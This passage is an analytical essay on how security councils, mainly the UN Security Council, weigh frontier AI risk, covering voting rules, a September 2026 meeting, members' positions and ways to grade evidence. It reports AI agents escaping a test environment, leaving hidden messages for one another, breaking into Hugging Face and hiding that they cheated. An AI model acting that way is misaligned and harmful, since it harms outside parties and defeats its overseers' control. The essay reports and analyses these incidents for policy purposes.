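# How Security Councils Would Assess and Respond to Advanced AI Risk

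## Security councils and the AI risks brought to them

A security council is a body that decides how to respond to security threats. The best known is the United Nations Security Council ("the Council"), which acts on behalf of all UN member states. Many governments also have a national security council, in which the head of government meets senior ministers and officials, and the NATO alliance has its North Atlantic Council. These bodies developed to deal with wars, weapons and terrorism, and began to consider artificial intelligence late. The Council held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

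What a council can do with a warning about AI depends mostly on who has to agree and on whom the decision then reaches.

### The UN Security Council

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, each member has one vote and a decision needs nine votes in favour. On anything other than procedure, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. In practice, according to the United Nations' *Voting system*, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if it has nine votes. Any seven members can also block a resolution by withholding their support.

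A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when it votes on binding measures after finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. If an AI system built in the United States or China caused harm, the government most responsible could therefore veto binding measures.

Permanent members cannot veto procedural votes, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* points out, though members argued in the UN's early years over what counted as procedural. The Charter's articles on procedure cover holding meetings, creating subsidiary bodies and letting states without a seat participate. Nine members can therefore probably get a warning heard over a permanent member's objection, even when they cannot get the Council to act on it.

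Meetings end in different ways, and newspaper reports often don't distinguish between them. The outcomes below follow the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Glossary*.

| How the meeting ends | Who has to agree | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine members, with no permanent member voting against | A numbered text, which may bind all UN members |
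| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | A numbered text, which the Council's president reads out in a public meeting |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | A UN press release without the status of a Council document |
| Debate without an agreed text | Nobody | Speeches and an official record |

A presidential statement ranks below a resolution, yet any of the fifteen members can hold one up, while only five can block a resolution alone. In September 2026 members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reportedly tense talks beforehand, partly over new wording on technology. Statements that all fifteen can accept tend to be general. For example, in a Swiss-drafted statement of October 2024, the Council committed itself to considering scientific advances more systematically, a commitment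 that is hard to oppose or enforce.

According to *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, a web supplement to a book on Council procedure, the legal force of a decision depends on its content, not its heading, and a presidential statement can in principle bind states as a resolution can. A statement that only expresses concern does not bind them.

A Security Council debate does not oblige anyone to act. Latvia convened an open debate on 24 November 2026, while it held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. There, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most capable AI systems and common methods to verify their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Latvia's ambassador had already told reporters that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, a task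 she left to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

### National security councils and the North Atlantic Council

National security councils differ from country to country, and the American one is only an example. Under the US statute (govinfo, *Title 50*), its members are the President, the Vice President, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, the director of the White House pandemic office, and anyone else the President adds. The President presides and can call in the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, or the National Cyber Director. A professional staff of up to 200 prepares the council's work.

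The US National Security Council works differently from the UN Security Council. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes it as an advisory body, and the statute sets no voting rule. Its members advise the President, who then gives orders within his legal powers. No foreign government has a say in his decisions, but his orders also carry no authority over a data centre in another country.

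Every NATO ally has a seat on the North Atlantic Council. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the Council doesn't vote or decide by majority. Instead, allies consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all. NATO describes this as "unanimity and common accord", but the Congressional Research Service (2003), which does research for the US Congress, distinguishes consensus from unanimity because unanimity would require each ally to state a vote in favour. Under consensus, a reluctant government can let a measure through without openly endorsing it. But any ally that objects can stop a decision, so even the smallest has a power that only the five permanent members have on the UN Security Council.

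Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty lets an ally bring any concern about its security to the North Atlantic Council. NATO counts nine uses of the article since 1949. The ambassadors on the council act on instructions from their capitals, and each country stays responsible for its own decisions.

### The day a warning arrives

Suppose that one morning a developer in California tells the White House that some of its AI agents have copied themselves onto rented servers in Germany and Brazil, and that it does not know how many copies are running. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction.)

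The President could convene his council by noon. He could ask the intelligence agencies whether they see the same activity, assign work to departments, and put officials in touch with the engineers most likely to know how to stop the agents. He would have to call other governments about the servers abroad.

Germany is a NATO ally, so either it or the United States could ask for consultations in Brussels, where the North Atlantic Council can meet at short notice. By evening the allies might have shared what they know and perhaps agreed on a common position. Brazil would not be there, and each ally would still control its own response.

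The Council could also meet the same day, because the Charter requires each member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. It could hear a briefing and, if all fifteen members agreed, issue a press statement. A resolution telling states to shut the copies down would need a draft that the United States, China and Russia were all willing to let pass, and governments would then have to carry out the shutdown. The Council therefore looks like the weakest of the three on day one, and slow drafting is poorly suited to dealing with an unknown number of copies on foreign servers. Still, it is the only one of the three where Brazil, China and the United States could all take part in the discussion, and the only one whose decisions every UN member has agreed to carry out.

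### Frontier AI and the three dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, which excludes a program that only reads X-rays. Because the most capable systems change over time, a warning about frontier AI needs a date. Agents built on these systems concern a security council more than chatbots do, because an agent can take a harmful action itself, while a chatbot's bad answer does damage only once a person acts on it.

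People who warn security councils about these systems mostly warn of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired that report, named all three in September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI raised much the same worries at that meeting.

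Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons work. It is the easiest of the three risks for a security council to grasp, because there is a culprit whom governments already know how to sanction or prosecute. There is also some evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They also cite company analyses indicating that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

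Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is costly or impossible. An agent that breaks out of a test, and that its developer soon stops, shows how loss of control might begin, but it doesn't meet the definition because regaining control was neither costly nor impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how full loss of control could occur if more capable agents kept running outside their operators' computers, in persistent networks that are difficult to contain. It also describes a less visible route, in which AI systems with aims their makers did not intend corrupt the development of their successors while fewer and fewer people are checking.

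Concentration of power is the risk that AI gives one company, state or small group capabilities so far beyond everyone else's that nobody can restrain it. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, or between branches of a government, work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to threaten or strike first. The Council has long dealt with states' fears of a rival's lead, but it is badly placed to deal with this case because the two countries that dominate AI development both hold vetoes. The evidence is also less organised than it is for other AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* has chapters on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control, but none on concentration of power.

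Other speakers list different risks. In November, Guterres began his list with AI-enabled targeting in war and AI-driven falsehoods, which he described as harms already happening.

### What an intelligence explosion would do to the timetable

All three dangers become harder to manage if AI progress speeds up sharply. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems doing AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months. When AI systems take over research tasks, a company in effect gains a bigger and faster workforce, which builds better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. This loop suits software better than hardware because a company can use an improved model in its own laboratory almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

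But good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Researchers measure the balance between these effects with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after AI does all the research. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if those values held after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

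The calculation assumes that AI does all of the research, which no company claims is happening, and that no other bottleneck appears. Computing power could easily be one. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and it is unclear whether they do. Training runs, which can last three months or more, might also limit how fast AI could improve. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed, though they expect newer systems to be getting close. An intelligence explosion therefore seems to be a real possibility of unknown probability, which is a kind of risk that security councils regularly deal with.

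Governments' own procedures would not speed up to match AI progress. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports once a year. If progress became ten times faster, ten years' worth at today's rate would occur between reports. Defences would also lag wherever they depend on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. Cyber defence may keep up better, since attack and defence could both accelerate. AI might also become superhuman in a few narrow fields well before it does so in general, which would give everyone more time. But a government cannot count on that, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it has to prepare its measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

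### Why the question reached security councils in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 made much of this harder for a sceptical minister to dismiss as speculation. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The same intrusion by a foreign hacker would clearly be a matter for the security services.

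The automation of AI research also moved fast in those months. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Because Anthropic measured its own work, the exact levels are less reliable, but measurement problems alone are unlikely to explain so large a rise in five months. Governments had begun to react by then. Before their leaders met in September, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security matters, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

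A call like the one from the imaginary developer in California would set off much the same work in any of these bodies. Officials first have to check the claim, preferably against evidence that the developer does not control, and then estimate how long they have before the danger arrives or becomes irreversible. They brief the council in terms that people without technical training can use, and the council, or the leader it advises, decides what to do. If the emergency has not happened yet, the decision should include a plan that specifies who will act, what sign will prompt them to act, and what powers they will have. When an incident occurs, governments respond with whatever they have prepared and coordinate with the other states whose territory, companies or computers it affects.

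## What the UN Security Council has been told and how its members answered

The Council has so far discussed AI in briefings and debates, not during an emergency. Between 2023 and 2026, the warnings members heard became much more specific, but members made less progress in agreeing on how to respond.

### The meetings before September 2026

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the UN's summary, Guterres said that generative AI "could be a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that AI was open to misuse and hard to predict, and that a system that improves understanding of biology could also help someone build a biological weapon. He asked governments to develop reliable ways to evaluate AI systems, because otherwise they risked handing the future to a few companies.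 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that current systems process information without understanding it, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents. China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, spoke in general terms. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

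The United States convened the next formal meeting in December 2024, with its Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, in the chair. Guterres called for "international guard-rails" to be put up quickly, while Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the UN. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as the expected briefers. According to the UN, David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the debate that super-powerful AI was about to flood people's lives and politics, and that "resilience" was the only way forward.

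Albania and the United Arab Emirates also organised an informal session on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Council members held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says the Council is increasingly aware of how AI could help or harm peace. As its title suggests, it is less positive about how well the Council has equipped itself.

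### Why France called the meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting of ministers during the General Assembly's busiest week. Citing Security Council Report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

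The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told reporters that the summer's incidents had prompted it. A month later, in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, he named two sets of incidents: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, and several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. He added in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that governments would be naive to think they knew of every incident.

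France set four questions for the meeting, which ABC Color took from Security Council Report:

- What risks do rapid advances in AI pose to world peace?
- How should states and other actors respond?
- Which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the threats?
- How can anyone evaluate and verify AI models as fast as companies develop them?

### What the briefers claimed

Bengio and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in the chamber. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. All four said that the speed of AI development brings risks and makes regulation difficult, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. They disagreed about the source of the danger and how much the companies are to blame.

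Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and does not run an AI company, was the harshest speaker. He told ambassadors that in recent months AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated. He said a human who did the same would have committed crimes. He accused the companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose. He also rejected their explanation that competition leaves them no choice. He said the race results from their own decisions, and since they say they would slow down if they could, they should do so.

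Altman gave the concentration of power as much weight as loss of control. He argued that no person, company or state should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* also reported that he said OpenAI had previously slowed its work on its own because of safety concerns. He proposed that companies should not build new systems without strong evidence that they can align them (make them pursue the aims people intend), monitor them and keep them safe. Applied strictly, that test could stop much current work, though the effect would depend heavily on who judges the evidence.

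Amodei warned of misuse, with biological weapons as his main example, and of loss of control. He thought that much more capable systems were at most a year or two away, and that the risks were serious enough to concern the Council, not only ministries of economics or information technology. He said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that no company could manage the risks alone.

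Delangue heads Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by those agents over five days. Yet Delangue was the least alarmed by powerful AI itself. He worried about unequal access to it, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue also asked people not to describe AI in human terms or with science-fiction images, which he thought could frighten the public into bad decisions.

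### What they asked for

The requests below come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), except the one for licensing, which comes from Stanciuc's report.

| Briefer | Requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident; a shared mechanism for reporting incidents; international agreements that promote technical ways to make AI safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
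| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents; secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share vulnerabilities and threats |
| Dario Amodei | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems that let states evaluate frontier AI and verify commitments; common global tests for misuse and loss of control; notification of incidents that matter for global security |
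| Clément Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; measures such as mandatory sharing of full agent traces; more use of open-source AI tools |

All four wanted governments to learn about incidents sooner and in more detail. That reporting depends on the definition Bengio requested. If one country reports every agent that leaves its test environment and another reports only damage to outsiders, nobody can tell from their figures which has the bigger problem.

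Delangue and Altman differed on who should receive the information. Delangue wanted the global community to be able to study full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Altman proposed secure channels for a limited group. Defenders could learn from a full trace how an attack worked, but so could the next attacker. Delangue's approach makes more sense if many defenders currently lack information, and Altman's if the trace reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

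Amodei's proposed ban on AI for biological weapons looks like the easiest item for states to endorse. It is less clear how they would check compliance, because the same system can also help with legitimate biology, as Clark had told the Council three years earlier. This is presumably why Amodei also asked for verification.

Governments could agree to everything in the table without a binding Council resolution. Some of it, such as mandatory sharing of traces, would need national laws.

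### How the permanent members answered

**The United States** wanted countries to build their own expertise and did not want a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He thought the UN should help countries share good domestic practice. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause" and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He used the word "superintelligence" throughout, which President Trump had just chosen to replace "artificial intelligence" in official US documents.

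There is a good case for part of this. An international regulator set up in a hurry would have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for the companies it would oversee. A government that cannot evaluate a model also cannot tell whether other governments are keeping an agreement about it. But national expertise is not enough when the harm crosses a border. Training more officials would not give Australia authority over the laboratory whose agent got into its government website.

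**China** wanted more cooperation and objected to American dominance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that development and security deserve equal weight. He criticized attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their lead through monopoly. He argued that exclusive groups of countries lead to incompatible systems and fragmented technical standards, which endanger everyone's security. 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството* reports that he also defended each state's right to choose its own AI products and urged support for open source. On military AI, he asked states to avoid arms races and leave the final decision with humans, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

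Delangue had just given Fu a useful example, since Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one. Common technical standards would also make it easier to compare test results between countries. The weak point is that open source makes an effective emergency response harder, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a government can reliably withdraw it.

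**Russia** agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. Consensus would let any participant hold up a decision, and talks held only between governments would seem to exclude AI companies. Russia and the United States reached similar conclusions for different reasons. The United States does not want to give up its lead, while Russia had already complained in 2024 that the West would write the rules.

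**France** went furthest in calling for international rules. Barrot said that companies should not develop capabilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control them, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for AI governance. He compared the situation to the start of the atomic age. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. That argument works best for misuse, while for loss of control France could point to the incidents.

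**The United Kingdom** published its speech in full as FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, argued that a government cannot "outsource to private companies" its first duty of protecting its people. He asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough government access to see what the companies are doing, and stronger defences in case testing fails. He said the companies had already offered that access and governments should hold them to it. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not propose a new UN body. Britain's AI security institute works closely with the United States and the leading laboratories, so the government can support both Kratsios on expertise and Barrot on common standards.

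### The elected members

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that others wrote. The big powers had mostly not raised this problem. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports similar demands from leaders across Africa, Asia and Latin America that week.

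Her point matters for safety as well as fairness. An agent can rent a server in any country that has data centres, and governments that had no part in writing the incident rules may have neither the staff nor much inclination to apply them. The few countries with frontier laboratories could probably agree on tests much faster without involving 190 others, but those tests would do little about a model already running in another country.

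Pakistan, another elected member, focused on nuclear weapons when the Council returned to the subject in November. Its delegate, Syed Haider Shah, warned that AI could cause miscalculation and leave leaders less time to decide. *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (News, 2026) reported that he wanted humans to keep control over nuclear use and states never to use AI to target nuclear command systems. Pakistan and a neighbour both have nuclear weapons, so this danger is more immediate for Pakistan than agents escaping from a laboratory in California.

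### What came out of the September meeting

The members do not appear to have agreed on any text. Barrot, who had initiated the meeting, called it the first step in an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irréversible". But two of the five governments with a veto had just told him that control belongs at the national level.

Outside the Council, Barrot joined a video meeting on 30 October about the oversight of advanced AI, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had organised. Afterwards he called for common rules and ways to ensure everyone follows them, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. The Council debated new technology and security at sea the same day, and Fu listed loss of control over autonomous systems among the dangers that states should address, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين تحذر من مخاطر إساءة استخدام التقنيات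 الناشئة على الأمن البحري*. The phrase's use in a debate about shipping within six weeks is some evidence that members had taken it in.

### Latvia's debate and the new expert group

Latvia's open debate on 24 November had a wider subject, conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change, and much of it was about drones, disinformation and peacekeeping. Latvia's ambassador had already said that the Council would leave global AI rules to the General Assembly, but the country's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, who chaired the debate, still made requests similar to those made in September. He wanted companies to test models before release, independent experts to evaluate them, and states to share information about incidents, according to MixNews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026).

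Guterres added that the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are, and that the Council has a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace, Xinhua reported. China's position had changed little since September. Fu told members not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, and he called the UN the main channel for governing technology, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين*.

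The most practical new development was an informal expert group on emerging threats, set up by Latvia and Greece. Global Issues reports that it first met on 18 November. The group cannot take decisions for the Council, but it could explain technical matters to ambassadors before an incident. Ambassadors who deal with Sudan and Ukraine in the same week have little time to learn what an agent trace is. How much the group helps will depend on what it discusses and whether the permanent members send people who know the subject.

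### The vote in the General Assembly

On the day of Latvia's debate, the General Assembly's Second Committee (economic and financial) approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft's title refers to support for the UN's scientific panel and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all states, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

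The draft had 13 paragraphs, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, India and China were among those in favour, according to 72news.ru.

The draft leaves out military uses of AI. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it opposes a monopoly of AI by a small group of countries and companies and asks for wider access for developing nations. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes a passage on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of inventing pretexts to delay decisions. He also said the resistance was clearest on technology sharing and development aid, so the dispute may have been more about access and money than about the UN bodies in the title.

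Fewer than half of the 178 delegations that took part voted yes. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Its votes are usually similar to the committee's because every UN member sits on both.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A chief executive who says that his product could endanger humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. In the same speech, Amodei described a discovery by Anthropic that might lead to new gene therapies. Regulation can also benefit large companies, which can afford tests and paperwork that would ruin a smaller rival. ABC Color reports that Amodei had proposed common safety standards that month, along with exemptions from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding. Laboratories might need such an exemption to agree to slow down, but they could also abuse it to fix prices or keep newcomers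 out. Trump went much further and called AI risks a "hoax".

Bengio acknowledged that many people think the warnings are a marketing stunt, but replied that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have confirmed it. Some of the best evidence also comes from people who don't sell frontier models. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, and Albanese disclosed the intrusion in Australia. OpenAI would also have little reason to advertise that its agents break into other people's computers.

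The companies' interests matter more when the companies make predictions or recommend remedies, because outsiders can't check a prediction the way they can check server logs. Delangue has interests too, since his company hosts open models and he recommended open-source tools. A government can accept that the incidents happened and still distrust every proposed remedy. Bengio did something close to this when he used the companies' admissions against them and asked for licensing.

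His claim that the companies could simply slow down is harder to assess. Altman and Amodei both said that their companies had slowed or would slow, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. That risk is a reason to have an agreement with outside checks, but it is no reason for a government to wait for the companies to arrange one.

### Is the Council the wrong forum?

The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, pointed out after the 2025 debate that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram. AI develops faster than diplomats can agree. Wagner's complaint about exclusion also applies here, because most countries have no seat on the Council, while all of them sit in the General Assembly. Interest in AI is wide there. In the Assembly's September debate,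 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five statements four years earlier.

The Assembly can also adopt texts that permanent members dislike. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. A separate text on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with Russia and the United States again opposed. These votes show what most governments want, but they don't bind the states that voted no, and those states own most of the weapons. The vote on Russia's draft showed that the Assembly was also divided on civilian AI.

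The objection seems right about writing detailed rules, and Latvia's ambassador more or less conceded it. It is much weaker for incidents. A cross-border attack that the victim cannot at first attribute to anyone is the sort of event governments have always brought to the Council, whether a person or an agent is behind it. Kratsios objected to global governance, but states can promise to tell each other about a dangerous agent without creating any. The United States had already discussed incident notification with China, so of the briefers' requests, this one may have the best chance of avoiding a veto.

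## Checking the evidence before it reaches a council

All four September briefers asked for incident reporting in some form. It would bring governments more warnings, and somebody would have to work out which of them are true. The officials who prepare a council's papers usually cannot run the AI system or read its records, so they depend on people who can, each of whom sees only part of the evidence.

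### Who can check a claim

The UN's own advisers are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Its 40 members come from 37 countries. They took up their posts in February 2026 and wrote a preliminary report in about six weeks, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. At the launch, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, gave the example of an exam that experts had designed to be too hard for AI, on which the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

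The panel makes no recommendations. Bengio said that recommending policies would politicise its work, and Ressa argued that leaving them out makes the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, she called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on them. A danger's absence from the report is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The members may have disagreed about it, or it may have emerged after the report's data end in May. The first full report is due in 2027. The panel can tell a council whether a warning fits the existing research, but it is not set up to test a model on the day a warning arrives.

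The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does a similar job for a different group of governments. It belongs to a series commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and both draw on published research that probably overlaps a good deal.

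National AI security institutes can run the models themselves, which neither panel does. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, some before release, and can give them all the same tasks. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Such institutes work for governments and can handle classified material, but they generally get early access to models through agreements with the companies.

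Intelligence agencies have almost the opposite strengths. They may learn about a foreign laboratory that would never let an inspector in, and they can look for the same attack on other networks. They are less likely to know why an AI agent did something, because any explanation would be in the developer's records, which take specialists to read.

Outside evaluators are private research groups that companies choose to give access. The most relevant to the July incident is METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Such groups have the expertise and sometimes get very detailed records, but they have no legal power to demand them.

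### Six questions for a warning

An official with a warning on the desk can put it through the following steps.

1. Separate what somebody observed from what they inferred. "The agent ran this command" is an observation, and "the agent was trying to escape" is an inference.
2. Ask who controlled the test and who chose the data that others got to see.
3. Look for independent replication. Ten news stories about one company's statement count as one source.
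4. Separate ability from tendency. A system that can break into a server may do so always, rarely or only when someone tells it to.
5. Ask whether the test conditions match the conditions in which people will use the system.
6. Write down what new evidence would change the judgement, and in which direction.

The official uses the first three steps to grade each claim. A claim is *confirmed* if two parties with separate records agree on it, *checked* if an outsider has examined one party's records, and *asserted* if it rests on one party's word. A single warning usually contains claims of all three grades, so one grade for the whole warning would hide the differences between them. The official uses the other three steps to decide how much each graded claim matters.

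### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

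Some of the agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Agents also used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' login details. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to break into the servers that run its live service.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and said the company did not know which model the agents used. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

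Earlier signs dated back to May, when agents began leaving each other messages, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software service. It repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

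Accounts of runaway agents can easily leave out these human decisions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar criticism of the UN panel's report, though he approves of a line in it that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, suggests separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. A council needs that separation too, because improving how models behave is a different remedy from improving how laboratories are run.

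### Grading the claims

The three main accounts come from Hugging Face, which had its server records; OpenAI, which had everything on its own side; and METR, which worked with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research and had what OpenAI gave it.

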